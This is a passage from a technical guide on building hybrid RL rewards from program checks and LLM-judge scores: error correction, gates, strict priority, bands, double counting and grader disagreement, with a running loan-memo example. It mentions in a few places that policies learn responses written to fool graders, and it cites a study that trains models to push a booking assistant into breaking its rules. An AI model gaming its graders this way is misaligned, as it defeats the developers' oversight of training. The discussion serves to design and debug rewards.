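| False negatives (b) | 10% | 5% |
| Average difference between a true pass and a true fail | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Corrected score for a pass | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| Corrected score for a fail | −0.20 | −0.01 |

These scores fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but they give the right averages. Of the responses that truly meet the judge's criterion, 90% get 1.13 and 10% get −0.20, which averages to 1. Of those that truly fail it, 15% get 1.13 and 85% get −0.20, which averages to 0.

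Subtracting the group average removes the a in the numerator, so in training the correction only changes the weights. The judge's verdicts count 1.33 times as much as before and the program's 1.06 times, which raises the judge's weight relative to the program's by about 25%.

The correction has no effect if the developer then normalizes each component separately, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any constant factor. Separate normalization gives both components the same spread, but it doesn't give them the same gap between a true pass and a true fail. When half of the responses truly meet each criterion, that gap is 1.50 on the judge's criterion and 1.88 on the program's, so the judge's is about a fifth smaller.

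The correction also amplifies the judge's mistakes, so a wrong verdict moves the score by 1.33 points instead of 1. Correcting makes sense if the weights express how important each criterion is and the developer wants to preserve that balance on average. But if the judge is very unreliable, the amplified errors may do more harm than the imbalance would without the correction. As a + b approaches 1, the verdicts carry almost no information and the correction factor grows without limit.

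### Estimating the error rates

To estimate a and b, a developer needs responses that people have labelled. Suppose people label 200 memos clear and 200 unclear. If the judge passes 30 of the unclear memos, a is 30/200 = 15%. If it fails 20 of the clear ones, b is 20/200 = 10%. With samples of this size, 1 − a − b is 0.75 ± about 0.065, so the correction factor could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 1.5.

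The sample needs enough responses of both kinds. If 90% of 400 memos are clear, only 40 unclear ones remain for estimating the false positive rate. Adding more unclear memos solves this, as long as the developer doesn't use the judge's verdicts to find them. If the unclear memos were all ones the judge had failed, its false positive rate would look like zero. The labels also need to be reliable, because every labeling mistake looks like a mistake by the judge.

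The same idea works for graded scores. Suppose the judge's clarity scores average 0.85 for memos that people call clear and 0.60 for memos they call unclear. The developer can subtract 0.60 from every score and divide by the difference, 0.25. The four loan responses then get clarity scores of 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0, and the check outweighs the judge by 2.2 to one instead of nine to one. Adding the check results gives A a total of 1.4 and D a total of 1.0, so A stays ahead. Because the constants don't depend on the group, nearly equal clarity scores remain nearly equal after the correction.

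Error rates can differ between criteria, and they also depend on the kind of response. Yu and colleagues created four types of faulty responses and measured how often each grading method gave them undeserved credit.

| Type of faulty response | Extractor and program check | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant to the question | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Wrong but plausible | 3.2% | 8.7% |
| No final answer | 10.5% | 13.9% |
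| Written to fool the grader | 21.4% | 13.7% |

The program check was more reliable on the first three types but less reliable on responses written to fool the grader. A correction based on ordinary mistakes would therefore give the wrong weights if the policy learned to write such responses. Error rates measured before training describe the responses the policy wrote then, so the developer needs to add fresh responses to the labelled sample during training.

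## Combining the scores: sums, gates and strict priority

Once the scores are on a common scale, the developer still has to decide whether a high score on one criterion can make up for failing another. For example, a loan memo might be unusually clear but give the borrower the wrong interest. A weighted sum would still reward its clarity. A gate withholds the reward unless the response meets a required criterion, so the memo would get no reward if the interest had to be correct.

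The same four responses can show how each rule works. A and B state the right interest and score 0.70 and 0.80 for clarity. C and D state the wrong interest and score 0.75 and 0.85.

### Weighted averages

A weighted average lets a high score on one component make up for a low score on another, at a rate set by the weights. If the check has weight w₁ and the judge has weight w₂, a response that fails the check needs w₁/w₂ more points from the judge to match one that passes. With equal weights that is a full point, which is the judge's entire range, so D can't overtake A. The rewards for A, B, C and D are then 0.85, 0.90, 0.375 and 0.425.

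The interest figure counts for less in the full loan rubric, where each of the five criteria has a fifth of the weight. A memo that gets only the interest figure wrong scores 0.8, while one that passes all three checks but is opaque and alarming scores 0.6. Each added criterion reduces the weight of the existing ones, even if the rubric writer didn't intend it to.

Peng and colleagues prevent this by averaging two pass-or-fail results, one from the code and one from the judge. Suppose the judge accepts a memo as clear at 0.80 or higher. A then gets a reward of 0.5, B gets 1, C gets 0 and D gets 0.5. A and D tie, so a correct figure in a slightly unclear memo gets the same reward as a wrong figure in a clear one.

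Weng and colleagues average three scores. If s_r is the rubric score, s_c the share of code checks passed and s_g the judge's overall score, the reward is

R = (s_r + s_c + αs_g) / (2 + α)

If a prompt has no code checks, the formula drops s_c and divides by 1 + α. During training, α falls linearly from 1 to 0 over 800 steps. Weng and colleagues expect responses to differ widely in overall quality at first and to become more alike later, when the overall score distinguishes less between them.

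As α falls during training, the weight of the code checks rises from a third to a half. Suppose the judge gives A, B, C and D overall scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, the interest check is the only code check, and clarity is the only rubric criterion. A then leads D by 0.77 to 0.58 at the start of training and by 0.85 to 0.425 at the end, so the same two responses produce a different training signal depending on when the policy writes them.

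The code score's total weight doesn't depend on how many checks a prompt has. If a word limit is the only check, it counts for half the reward, as much as the entire rubric, while five checks would count for a tenth each. A developer who considers the word limit minor would have to add a weight for it.

### Products and gates

Peng and colleagues note that their two scores could also be multiplied. Only B would earn anything, because only B passes on both sides. Multiplying prevents a pass on one side from making up for a failure on the other, but it also makes rewards much rarer. Suppose a response passes the code side 40% of the time and the judge's side 30% of the time, independently. Under the average, 58% of responses earn at least half the reward. Under the product, only 12% earn anything, and a group of 16 has a 13% chance of containing no successful response.

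A gate applies the same idea to selected criteria, such as those that Yu and colleagues mark as essential. They give each criterion a weight from 1 to 3 and compute

reward = m_content × m_format × (w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ)

Each m is either 0 or 1. The content gate closes, which sets m_content to 0, in two situations:

- At least one essential criterion scores below 0.5.
- At least two essential criteria score from 0.5 up to, but not including, 1.

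The format gate gives zero to a response that gets stuck repeating itself or mixes languages. A response that exceeds the length limit also receives zero. The sum isn't divided by the total weight, but normalizing the rewards within the group makes this irrelevant.

If the interest figure is essential and clarity is additional, A and B keep their scores of 0.85 and 0.90. C and D both get zero, so training no longer rewards D for being clearer than C.

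The rule about partly met criteria creates a sharp drop in reward. If clarity and tone were both essential, a memo with full marks for clarity and half marks for tone would keep its reward, but one with half marks for each would lose all of it, including what it earned for getting the interest right.

*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate that closes when a response does something forbidden. Its models answer questions about images, and the reward blends a score for the final answer with the weighted share of rubric criteria met. Some criteria describe pitfalls, such as a common hallucination. A response that falls into one loses the credit for both the answer and the rubric, but a response earns no credit for avoiding one. This kind of gate suits the rule that a memo must not promise approval of the loan.

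Tian and colleagues also developed a version that never merges the verdicts into one reward. It normalizes each criterion separately within the group. When the judge can identify the sentence that led to its verdict, the credit applies only to the tokens up to the end of that sentence. If a loan memo states the interest in its second paragraph, for example, the credit for that figure would not apply to an alarming final paragraph. This version did better than one score for the whole response, although the comparison tested the separate normalization and the token limit together.

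A gate's main weakness is that the policy learns nothing from a group in which every response fails. If 5% of responses state the right interest, a group of eight contains no correct one about two-thirds of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Yu and colleagues, who sample eight responses per prompt, first run the untrained model eight times on each prompt and keep the prompt only if at least one response gets no credit on an essential criterion. This removes prompts the model has already mastered but keeps those on which all eight responses fail, and these waste computation until the policy improves.

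### A relative score behind an absolute gate

Yu and colleagues rescale scores within each group before applying their gate. When every response in a group scores above the threshold on a criterion, the rescaling gives the lowest 0.5 and the highest 1. But the gate treats a criterion as only partly met if the rescaled score is below 1, regardless of how the rest of the group scored.

Suppose four responses copy two lines of text from an image. Each line is an essential criterion with a weight of 1, and a program scores the copied line by its similarity to the correct text. The rescaling threshold is 0.5.

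| | Original scores | Rescaled scores | Sum | Reward after the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Response 2 | 0.94 and 1.00 | 0.70 and 1.00 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Response 3 | 0.98 and 0.96 | 0.90 and 0.80 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Response 4 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Response 1 copied both lines with 90% similarity and gets zero. Response 3 also gets zero, although its original scores add up to 1.94, the same as response 2's. Response 3's small errors are spread over two lines instead of one, so the gate counts two partly met criteria. The advantages are −0.99 for responses 1 and 3, +0.83 for response 2 and +1.15 for response 4.

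In a weaker group, where the other three responses scored between 0.60 and 0.85 on both lines, response 1's scores of 0.90 would be rescaled to 1, and it would be the only response to receive any reward. If all four responses scored 0.90 on both lines, they would all receive full credit, so the policy would learn nothing.

More generally, when every essential criterion has a graded check and every score is above the threshold, a response keeps its reward only if it has the best score in its group on all but one of the criteria. With five such criteria, a whole group of good responses could easily end up with zero. This problem affects only checks that give partial credit, which in this system are the text, box and point checks.

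Applying the gate to the original scores would not be enough. Two scores of 0.90 would still count as two partly met criteria, and response 1 would get zero whichever responses it was grouped with. The developer also needs to decide how high a graded score must be for the criterion to count as fully met. If a text similarity of 0.90 is high enough, all four responses pass the gate and can be ranked by their rescaled scores of 1.0, 1.7, 1.7 and 2.0.

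### Strict priority

Liu and Wang rank responses first by how many hard rules they meet and use quality only to separate ties. If a response meets h hard rules and the judge scores its m principles from 0 to 100, the reward is

S = h + (p₁ + … + pₘ) / (101m)

The second part can't exceed 100/101, so even perfect scores on every principle add slightly less than passing one hard rule. With the interest as a hard rule and clarity as a principle, A to D score 1.69, 1.79, 0.74 and 0.84.

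These rewards are almost exactly twice the equal-weight average, so the advantages are the same. Strict priority makes a difference only when there are more criteria. The full loan rubric has three checks as hard rules and two judged principles. Under strict priority, an opaque and alarming memo that passes every check scores 3.00, while a clear and candid memo that is 40 words too long scores 2.99. A plain average would give them 0.6 and 0.8.

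Dividing the rule's score by the highest possible score gives a weighted average in which each check has a weight of about 0.25 and each judged criterion about 0.12, instead of 0.2 for all five. A developer can therefore get strict priority from an ordinary weighted sum, as long as the hard rules are scored 0 or 1 and all the judged criteria together weigh less than one hard rule.

A response can still make up for failing one hard rule by passing another. A memo with the wrong interest figure and a table passes as many rules as one with the right figure and no table, so the clearer memo ranks higher. If the interest figure matters more than the table, it needs a higher weight or its own gate.

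Strict priority also depends heavily on accurate hard-rule verdicts. Suppose a checker misreads "EUR 1.800" in a correct memo with a clarity score of 95. That memo gets 0.94, while a correct memo with a clarity score of 20 gets 1.20, so the checker's mistake outweighs a 75-point difference in the judge's scores. Huang and colleagues found that such mistakes are common outside mathematics. A developer could lower the weight of such a check in a weighted average, but not under strict priority.

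The same danger arises when a judge has to check a hard rule. If the judge wrongly decides that a memo promises approval of the loan, the memo loses more points than it can gain on all its principles.

### Confining the judge to bands

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, also rank every response that passes the check above every response that fails it. Their method, HERO, combines a program that checks mathematical answers with a reward model. It first divides the group into responses that passed and responses that failed. Within each set, it rescales the reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1. If q is the rescaled score, the reward is

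- −α + 2αq for a response that failed the check
- (1 − β) + 2βq for a response that passed it

With α and β both at 0.05, failing responses get between −0.05 and 0.05, and passing ones get between 0.95 and 1.05. If the clarity scores are used in place of the reward model's, A gets 0.95, B gets 1.05, C gets −0.05 and D gets 0.05.

The design reflects the errors that Tao and colleagues measured on 750 answers to mathematics problems that are hard to check. Their best program accepted 68.4% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. With a low cut-off, the reward model accepted 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones. It therefore makes sense to use the program for the main division between answers and the reward model for finer distinctions.

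Tao and colleagues compared HERO with simpler combinations. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model trained on problems with easily checked answers. The last column is for a test whose answers are hard to check.

| Reward | Easy-to-check tests | Hard-to-check test |
|---|---|---|
| Program only | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Weighted sum, program's weight 0.1 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
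| Weighted sum, program's weight 0.5 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Weighted sum, program's weight 0.9 | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO without extra weight for difficult prompts | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The weighted sums did no better than the program alone, to within half a point. If they used the reward model's raw scores, which spread over several points, even a small weight could have given the reward model a large influence. The comparison may therefore reflect the harm from not normalizing the scores as much as the benefit of bands.

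Most of the improvement came from ranking the failing responses. When Tao and colleagues varied the scores only within the failing band, accuracy was 61.4% on the easy-to-check tests and 68.4% on the hard-to-check one. The comparison run, which appears to have varied only the passing band, reached 59.4% and 62.2%. One likely reason is that some responses that fail the check are correct answers the program couldn't read. The reward model can rank these above the wrong answers, and if the whole group fails, a misread answer can receive the highest advantage. If any responses in the group pass, the misread answer still ranks below them.

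Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with one ten times the size made little difference. Accuracy rose from 62.0% to 62.8% on the easy-to-check tests and fell from 73.2% to 71.4% on the hard-to-check test. Narrow bands worked best on easily checked problems. For a mixture of problems, Tao and colleagues recommend setting α to 0.1 or 0.2, because the program misses more there.

A narrow band limits the reward model only when some responses pass and others fail. If all four loan memos state the right interest, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small differences between their scores, so halving the band's width would change nothing. HERO thus avoids a gate's lack of training signal, but when all responses in a group pass or all fail, it depends entirely on the reward model. In a sample of mixed groups from training, that model usually ranked correct answers above wrong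 ones, but in 13.7% of groups it did little better than chance.

HERO also gives extra weight to difficult prompts, meaning those on which the reward model's scores vary widely. As written, the formula multiplies every reward in a group by the same number, which ordinary GRPO would cancel when it divides by the group's standard deviation. The weight can have an effect only if the system applies it to the advantages or skips that division.

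### A quality bonus for responses that pass

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained models using only program checks as the reward. Each prompt had up to six constraints, such as a sentence limit or a required word, and the reward was a weighted sum of the check results for each constraint. A model based on Tulu 3 improved from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, their own test with unfamiliar constraints, but fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval, which measures the general quality of answers.

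Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once. Many models write a sensible recipe but break the rule, while models trained on program checks tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe. They recommend adding a signal from a preference reward model to balance rule-following with the quality of the response.

A developer can add this signal without letting style pay for broken constraints by giving a bonus only to responses that pass:

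r = v + b, if the response meets every constraint and its quality score reaches a set level
r = v, otherwise

Here v is the reward from the checks and b is the bonus. With a bonus of 0.5 and a required clarity of 0.80, A gets 1, B gets 1.5, and C and D get 0. D's clarity adds nothing to its score because D does not qualify for the bonus.

The bonus helps only if the policy sometimes writes a response that is both good and compliant. If every recipe without repeated words is bad, none of them reaches the required quality, and the policy still learns to write bad recipes that follow the rule. A weighted sum could score a very good recipe with one repeated word above a bad one that follows the rule. Which is better depends on whether the user wanted the rule followed even if the recipe is bad.

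### Letting the judge combine the verdicts

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees all the criteria with their importance labels and gives the response a single score from 1 to 10.

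Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but harder to tune and potentially brittle. A judge that sees the whole response can recognize that a missing caveat is harmless in one memo and dangerous in another, while a fixed weight of 0.7 penalizes both omissions equally.

The exact weights may matter less than the choice of criteria. In a separate test on medical conversations, training with the full rubric led to a score of 37.2%. The score rose to 38.8% when the importance labels were removed and fell to 34.9% when only the essential criteria were kept.

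Implicit aggregation is risky for a hybrid reward because the judge can ignore the program's results. A developer could tell the judge that D failed the interest check, but no formula would stop the judge from giving D an 8 for its excellent explanation. It would also be hard to tell from the score whether the judge had taken the check into account. It is safer to let the judge combine clarity, tone and other judged criteria into one score, and to use a fixed rule to combine that score with the checks.

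### Choosing a rule

The next table gives the advantages of A to D under each fixed rule, using GRPO's usual normalization. The yes-or-no rules and the bonus require a clarity score of at least 0.80. The last column shows whether the policy would still learn anything if all four responses stated the wrong interest.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Signal if all fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | +0.89 | +1.10 | −1.10 | −0.89 | yes |
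| Average of two yes-or-no scores | 0 | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 | yes |
| Product of two yes-or-no scores | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | no |
| Gate on the interest | +0.94 | +1.06 | −1.00 | −1.00 | no |
| Strict priority | +0.89 | +1.10 | −1.10 | −0.89 | yes |
| Bands of ±0.05 | +0.90 | +1.09 | −1.09 | −0.90 | yes |
| Bonus of 0.5 after a pass | +0.58 | +1.35 | −0.96 | −0.96 | no |

For a rubric this small, four of the seven rules produce nearly the same advantages, so it matters little which of those four a developer picks. Turning the clarity score into a yes or no makes a bigger difference. Under the product rule, A gets no credit for its correct interest because its clarity is 0.10 below the required level.

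A gate suits a non-negotiable requirement, provided the check rarely rejects correct responses and the policy already passes it fairly often. When passes are rare, a developer could start with a weighted average and add the gate later, or multiply the reward of failing responses by 0.2 instead of 0. With that softer gate, C and D would get 0.075 and 0.085, and responses would still be ranked even in a group where all of them fail.

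Bands and strict priority make sense when a pass is reliable but failures are common, as in difficult mathematics. If the check often rejects correct answers, a weighted average that gives the check less weight loses less of the information in the judge's score. None of these rules can correct for a check with many false positives, and bands and strict priority make that problem worse because they rank every wrongly accepted response above every rejected one.

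### Writing the rule in code

OpenEnv, an open library for building training environments, has ready-made parts for most of these rules. Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, a tutorial for the library, uses the word "rubric" for any piece of code that returns a score, from a single check to a complete reward. `WeightedSum` adds several scores using weights that must total 1. `Gate` returns 0 if a score is below a threshold and otherwise returns the score unchanged. `Sequential` runs several rubrics in order and returns 0 as soon as one of them does. `LLMJudge` sends a prompt to a language model and extracts a number from the reply.

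A reward for the loan memo with a gate on the interest could look like this, once the developer has written the individual checks and judge prompts:

```python
reward = Sequential(
    Gate(InterestCheck(), threshold=1.0),
    WeightedSum(
        [WordLimitCheck(), TableCheck(), clarity_judge, tone_judge],
        weights=[0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25],
    ),
)
```

If the interest is wrong, the reward is 0 and the system never calls the judges, which saves time and money. A gate's effect depends on its position. One of the tutorial's examples puts a gate that checks whether code compiles inside a `WeightedSum`, with a weight of 0.2. Code that doesn't compile loses only that 0.2 and can still earn up to 0.3 for its style.

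The library has no separate component for strict priority, but `WeightedSum` can produce it. With three checks and one combined judge score between 0 and 1, weights of 0.251 for each check and 0.247 for the judge add up to 1 and keep the judge's weight below that of a single check.

The tutorial's example prompts the judge for a clarity rating from 0 to 10, but the `normalize` setting limits the extracted number to the range from 0 to 1 instead of dividing it by 10. Ratings of 1 and 10 would both become 1, so nearly every memo would get full marks for clarity. The developer should prompt for a number between 0 and 1 or divide the rating by 10 before using it.

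Each part also stores its latest score, so training code can log the checks and the judges separately. But when a gate stops the sequence early, the judges that didn't run would still hold their scores from an earlier response. The log should record which parts ran, or it will show an earlier memo's clarity score for the current one.

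## Where the two graders contradict or double-count each other

One mistake can lower two components of the reward, and the program and the judge can reach opposite verdicts on the same requirement. The rules for combining scores nonetheless treat each component as separate evidence about the response. The developer can't see double-counting or disagreement in the final reward, so they need a log with a record for every criterion of every response. Yu and colleagues' grading model outputs a list of such records. A useful record also includes the value the program compared, the exact text each grader received, and the version of the judge.

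The version matters because the company that hosts a judge can change the model during training. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 2,377 school essays. In all five comparisons between an older model and its successor, the newer one was clearly harsher or more lenient, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts. If a judge suddenly disagrees with the program more often, rescoring a fixed set of memos will show whether the judge or the policy has changed.

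### One mistake, two penalties

Suppose a loan memo gets everything right except the interest, which it gives as 1,910 euros. With five equally weighted criteria, failing the interest check should lower the reward from 1 to 0.8. But the judge also gives the explanation only half credit because of the wrong figure, which lowers the reward to 0.7. A memo whose only fault is its length still gets 0.8, so training penalizes the wrong figure more heavily, although the developer gave both criteria the same weight.

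Some of the overlap may be fair, since a memo with the wrong result may also explain the calculation badly. But a final answer is a poor guide to the reasoning behind it. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems step by step. It found that 49.9% of the steps were correct in solutions with a wrong final answer, and 18.2% were wrong in solutions with the right one. A judge that marks down a whole explanation because the final answer is wrong will therefore often be unfair.

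The halo effect makes such unfairness more likely. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes this effect in judges that give similar scores for different qualities even when a response is objectively weaker on some of them. When Sunkavalli had each quality of an essay scored in a separate call, the effect fell by half. But separate calls can't entirely remove the double penalty, because the judge still reads the wrong figure in the memo.

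Double counting appears in the log as a lower average explanation score among memos that fail the interest check. To test whether the judge is causing this, a developer could take 50 correct memos, replace the simple-interest calculation in each with an equally clear compound-interest one, and score both versions. Changing only the final figure wouldn't be a fair test, because "10,000 × 0.06 × 3 = 1,910" is an arithmetic error that should lower the explanation score. If the score falls when the new calculation is just as easy to follow, the judge is penalizing the result.

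The simplest fix is to tell the judge to assess whether a lay reader can follow the calculation and to ignore whether the result is correct. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly advises rubric writers not to punish one error several times. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends removing redundant criteria and adjusting the weights of correlated ones. Adjusting the weights is riskier in this case. If the developer lowers the weight of the interest check to allow for the judge's deduction, a response with a wrong figure will lose too few points whenever the judge doesn't deduct for it.

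A gate makes the overlap harmless. If a correct interest figure is mandatory, a memo that gets it wrong receives no reward, regardless of how the judge scores the explanation.

### The same requirement in the rubric and the checkers

Weng and colleagues build the rubric and the code checkers separately, so a 200-word limit can appear in both. They ask the rubric writer for criteria on format and key constraints, and they mention length for creative writing. They also tell the rubric writer not to punish an error more than once, but this rule covers only the rubric's own criteria, and the instructions don't mention the code checkers.

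If the limit is the only code check and also one of five equal rubric criteria, a memo that breaks it loses 1/3 through the code score and 1/15 through the rubric, or 0.40 in total. It may lose a little more through the judge's overall score. By the end of training, when the overall score no longer counts, the penalty has risen to 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

This calculation assumes that the judge notices the extra words. When Rao and Callison-Burch tested *Autorubric* on chatbot conversations, a judge identified 70% of replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. A judge like this would give most over-long memos full credit for length. The duplicate criterion would then add the same amount to nearly every reward and affect the ranking only when the judge happened to notice a violation, so it would mostly add noise.

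Duplicates distort rankings more under strict priority, which Liu and Wang use. If the word limit appears twice among the hard rules, a memo that is 40 words too long breaks two rules and ranks below any memo whose only violation is a missing table. Without the duplicate, each memo breaks one rule, and their order depends on the judged qualities.

Yu and colleagues largely avoid the problem by keeping one list of criteria and sending each criterion to a single grader. A system with two lists can extract the code constraints first, then show them to the rubric writer and ask it to leave them out.

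Comparing the text of the criteria afterwards is less effective. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), models in several roles write criteria for the same prompt, and the system removes only exact duplicates, so it would keep both "At most 200 words" and "keeps to the requested length". The paper argues that asking a model to merge similar criteria adds another judgement that may be biased, and that a requirement several roles raise independently may be especially important. The second argument doesn't apply to a rubric and a set of checkers, because the word limit in both comes from the same sentence in the prompt. The risk of bias is also smaller here, because the model only has to decide whether a criterion repeats an item on a short list.

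### Opposite verdicts on one requirement

If the program counts 185 words and passes a memo that the judge marks as too long, the judge may have miscounted. It may also be grading wordiness rather than word count, since a 185-word memo can still contain unnecessary sentences. In that case both verdicts are right, and the developer should separate the two requirements so that the program checks the word limit and the judge grades a criterion such as "contains no sentences the borrower doesn't need".

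The program may also have miscounted. The sample word counter in Weng and colleagues' instructions recognizes Chinese characters and strings of Latin letters but not numbers, so it counts "1,800 euros" as one word. It would count a 210-word memo containing 15 numbers as 195 words and pass it, and a judge that called the memo too long would be right.

When both graders score the same requirement, the log should show how often each combination of verdicts occurs. The direction of the disagreements is more informative than their total number. If the program often fails responses that the judge passes, the check may be too strict or the judge too lenient. Changes over time are also informative, because training can make responses that benefit from a grader's error more common.

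In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) recorded such a change. They trained models to pose as customers and lead a flight-booking assistant into breaking its rules, with a reward for each violation. Programs checked 16 of the 20 rules, and the other four relied partly on a judge. One of those four required the assistant to get explicit confirmation before it changed a booking. In one training run, the number of violations the judge reported for this rule rose from 133 to 302, but a program that checked the same rule confirmed none of them.

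Two people then labelled 208 cases involving the four judged rules. They agreed with each other almost perfectly, but the judge matched their labels in only 39.6% of cases, and every violation it had reported of the confirmation rule was a false alarm. Mishra and colleagues rescored all the models with programs. The best models now exposed violations of 55% of the rules instead of 60%, and the ranking of the methods did not change. Both annotators were co-authors of the study, and the programs may miss violations that depend on meaning. Even so, a rising count of violations that the program never confirms is a clear reason to stop and investigate.

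### Graders that read different text

Many policies write out their reasoning before they answer. If the program receives the reasoning and the memo while the judge receives only the memo, a 185-word memo that follows 600 words of reasoning fails the word limit, even though the judge does not penalize its length. In the log, the word-limit check fails for almost every response, and the recorded word count is far above the length of the memo. The reasoning can also break a ban on certain words by mentioning the ban. Weng and colleagues remove the reasoning with a fixed parser before they evaluate their trained models on benchmarks, and the reward calculation needs the same step.

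Formatting causes smaller differences. A model usually marks bold text with asterisks and tables with vertical bars, which the user never sees. Weng and colleagues' sample check for a response that must begin with "Sure!" requires that exact text at the start, so it would reject a response that puts the word in bold. Their sample paragraph counter splits the text at blank lines, so it would count five paragraphs in a memo with a title, three paragraphs and a table. Most readers, and probably the judge, would count three. Such cases could be common, because paragraph counts make up 22% of the constraints that Weng and colleagues extracted.

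To fix this, a single function should prepare the text for both graders. It should always remove the reasoning. For word counts, paragraph counts and opening words, it should also convert the markup into the text the user sees. A check for a table or a code block still needs the original markup, so the function has to keep both versions and record which one each grader used.

### Missing results

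Weng and colleagues count a check that keeps crashing as failed. Suppose the only code check is a word limit, and four loan memos all meet it and get 0.85 for both their rubric score and their overall score. Each memo's reward should be (0.85 + 0.85 + 1) / 3 = 0.90. If the check keeps crashing on one memo, its reward drops to 0.57. With the fixed multiplier of 6, that memo gets an advantage of −1.5 and the others get +0.5, so the policy learns from a software error.

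Dropping the code score for that memo alone would give it 0.85, which is much closer to the right reward. But if the check crashed on a memo that breaks the limit, dropping the score would raise that memo's reward from 0.57 to 0.85. It is safer to drop the check for all responses in the group, or to discard the group if crashes are common. The log should record "missing" as a separate result, because a crash logged as a failure looks like a mistake by the policy.

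A whole component can also be missing. Weng and colleagues' formula drops the code score when a prompt has no working checkers. This raises the rubric's share of the reward from a third to a half at the start of training, and from a half to all of it by the end.

This doesn't distort comparisons within a group, because every response to the prompt gets the same formula, but it does change how strongly different prompts influence training. At the start, failing one of five equal rubric criteria lowers the reward by 0.067 on a prompt with checks and by 0.10 on a prompt without them. Multiplying by 6 makes these differences 0.4 and 0.6. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would remove this effect when responses differ only on the rubric, but Weng and colleagues skip that step. A developer who wants the same criterion to count equally across prompts can keep the original divisor for prompts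 without checks. The rubric's share then stays at a third, and every response to those prompts gets a constant code score.

A prompt can also end up without checks because the system discarded a faulty checker. A word limit, for example, is then enforced only if the rubric also includes it. This is the best argument for putting the same requirement in both the checks and the rubric, but the developer can get the same protection by adding the requirement to the rubric only when its checker has been discarded.

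### Scoring the same responses repeatedly

Weng and colleagues repeatedly scored the same 16 responses to each of 100 prompts. They measured how often advantages changed sign and how often the ranking contradicted the code checks.

| Measure | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| The top-ranked response passes every check | 48.0% | 69.5% |
| A response that passes fewer checks ranks above one that passes more | 14.8% | 3.1% |
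| A response's advantage changes sign between scoring runs | 18.6% | 11.8% |

Part of the improvement is built in, because the same checkers supply the code score and determine whether a ranking counts as correct in the first two rows. With equal weights, a response that passes k more of the n checks can rank lower only if the sum of its rubric and overall scores is more than k/n lower. If the prompt has only one check, the sum must be more than one point lower, out of a possible two. The formula would therefore reduce contradictions even if a checker were wrong. If a program rejected a good memo because of its table borders, ranking that memo lower would count as an improvement.

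The sign changes in the last row don't depend on whether the checkers are right, so they don't measure accuracy. Any fixed score that differs between responses would make the advantages more stable, even one that rewarded memos for containing the letter q.

The results without code are more informative. In 52% of scoring runs, the response ranked first by the model-based scores broke at least one checkable constraint. Some of these errors may have been unavoidable, because Weng and colleagues didn't require each group to include a response that passed every check. The choice of prompts also exaggerates how much code helps training as a whole, since code doesn't affect the ranking when all responses pass the same checks.

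A fairer test needs labels that don't come from the same checkers. The effect was smaller on RewardBench v2, which has some labels of this kind. Adding code raised accuracy on precise instructions from 68.3 to 71.0 and the overall score from 84.7 to 85.1.

### Who should win a disagreement

Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed formula does not resolve severe disagreement between components. Suppose one memo passes every code check but gets 0.2 on the rubric and 0.3 for overall quality. Another fails every check but gets 0.8 and 0.7. If the three components are weighted equally, both memos receive 0.5. That may be acceptable if the scores measure different qualities. But if both graders assessed the same requirement, one of them is wrong, and averaging the scores only halves the error.

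The formula for combining the scores gives one grader priority. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) allows a program's result to act either as a gate or as an amount added to the judge's score. The judge compares two responses on each criterion, on a scale from −2 to 2. If passing the program's check adds one point, the judge's strong preference for the other response can outweigh it, whereas a gate would prevent this.

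When the two graders disagree about counts, required words or other properties of the text, the final score should use the program's result, provided the program has passed test cases with known answers. The judge should then stop grading that requirement.

When a correct answer can be written in several ways, a program's acceptance is usually more reliable than its rejection. *StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark for learning olympiad skills from textbooks, sends every answer that its rules reject to a model judge. The rules rejected 5,981 of 6,720 answers, and the judge accepted 1,753 of those (29.3%) as equivalent to the correct answer. The benchmark uses only the rules as a training reward and keeps the judge for evaluation. This avoids rewarding the judge's mistakes, but if all the judge's acceptances are right, the reward recognizes only 739 of 2,492 correct answers. Huang and colleagues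 got better training results by adding a fallback model, so withholding credit is not always safer.

A model judge should not overrule every rejection by the program. Tao and colleagues describe a strict program that rejected the correct answer f(x) = 2x because of its formatting. The model judge accepted that answer, but it also accepted solution sets that were only partly correct. After a rejection, asking the judge whether the response states the same value as the reference answer in another notation is safer than asking whether the response seems right.

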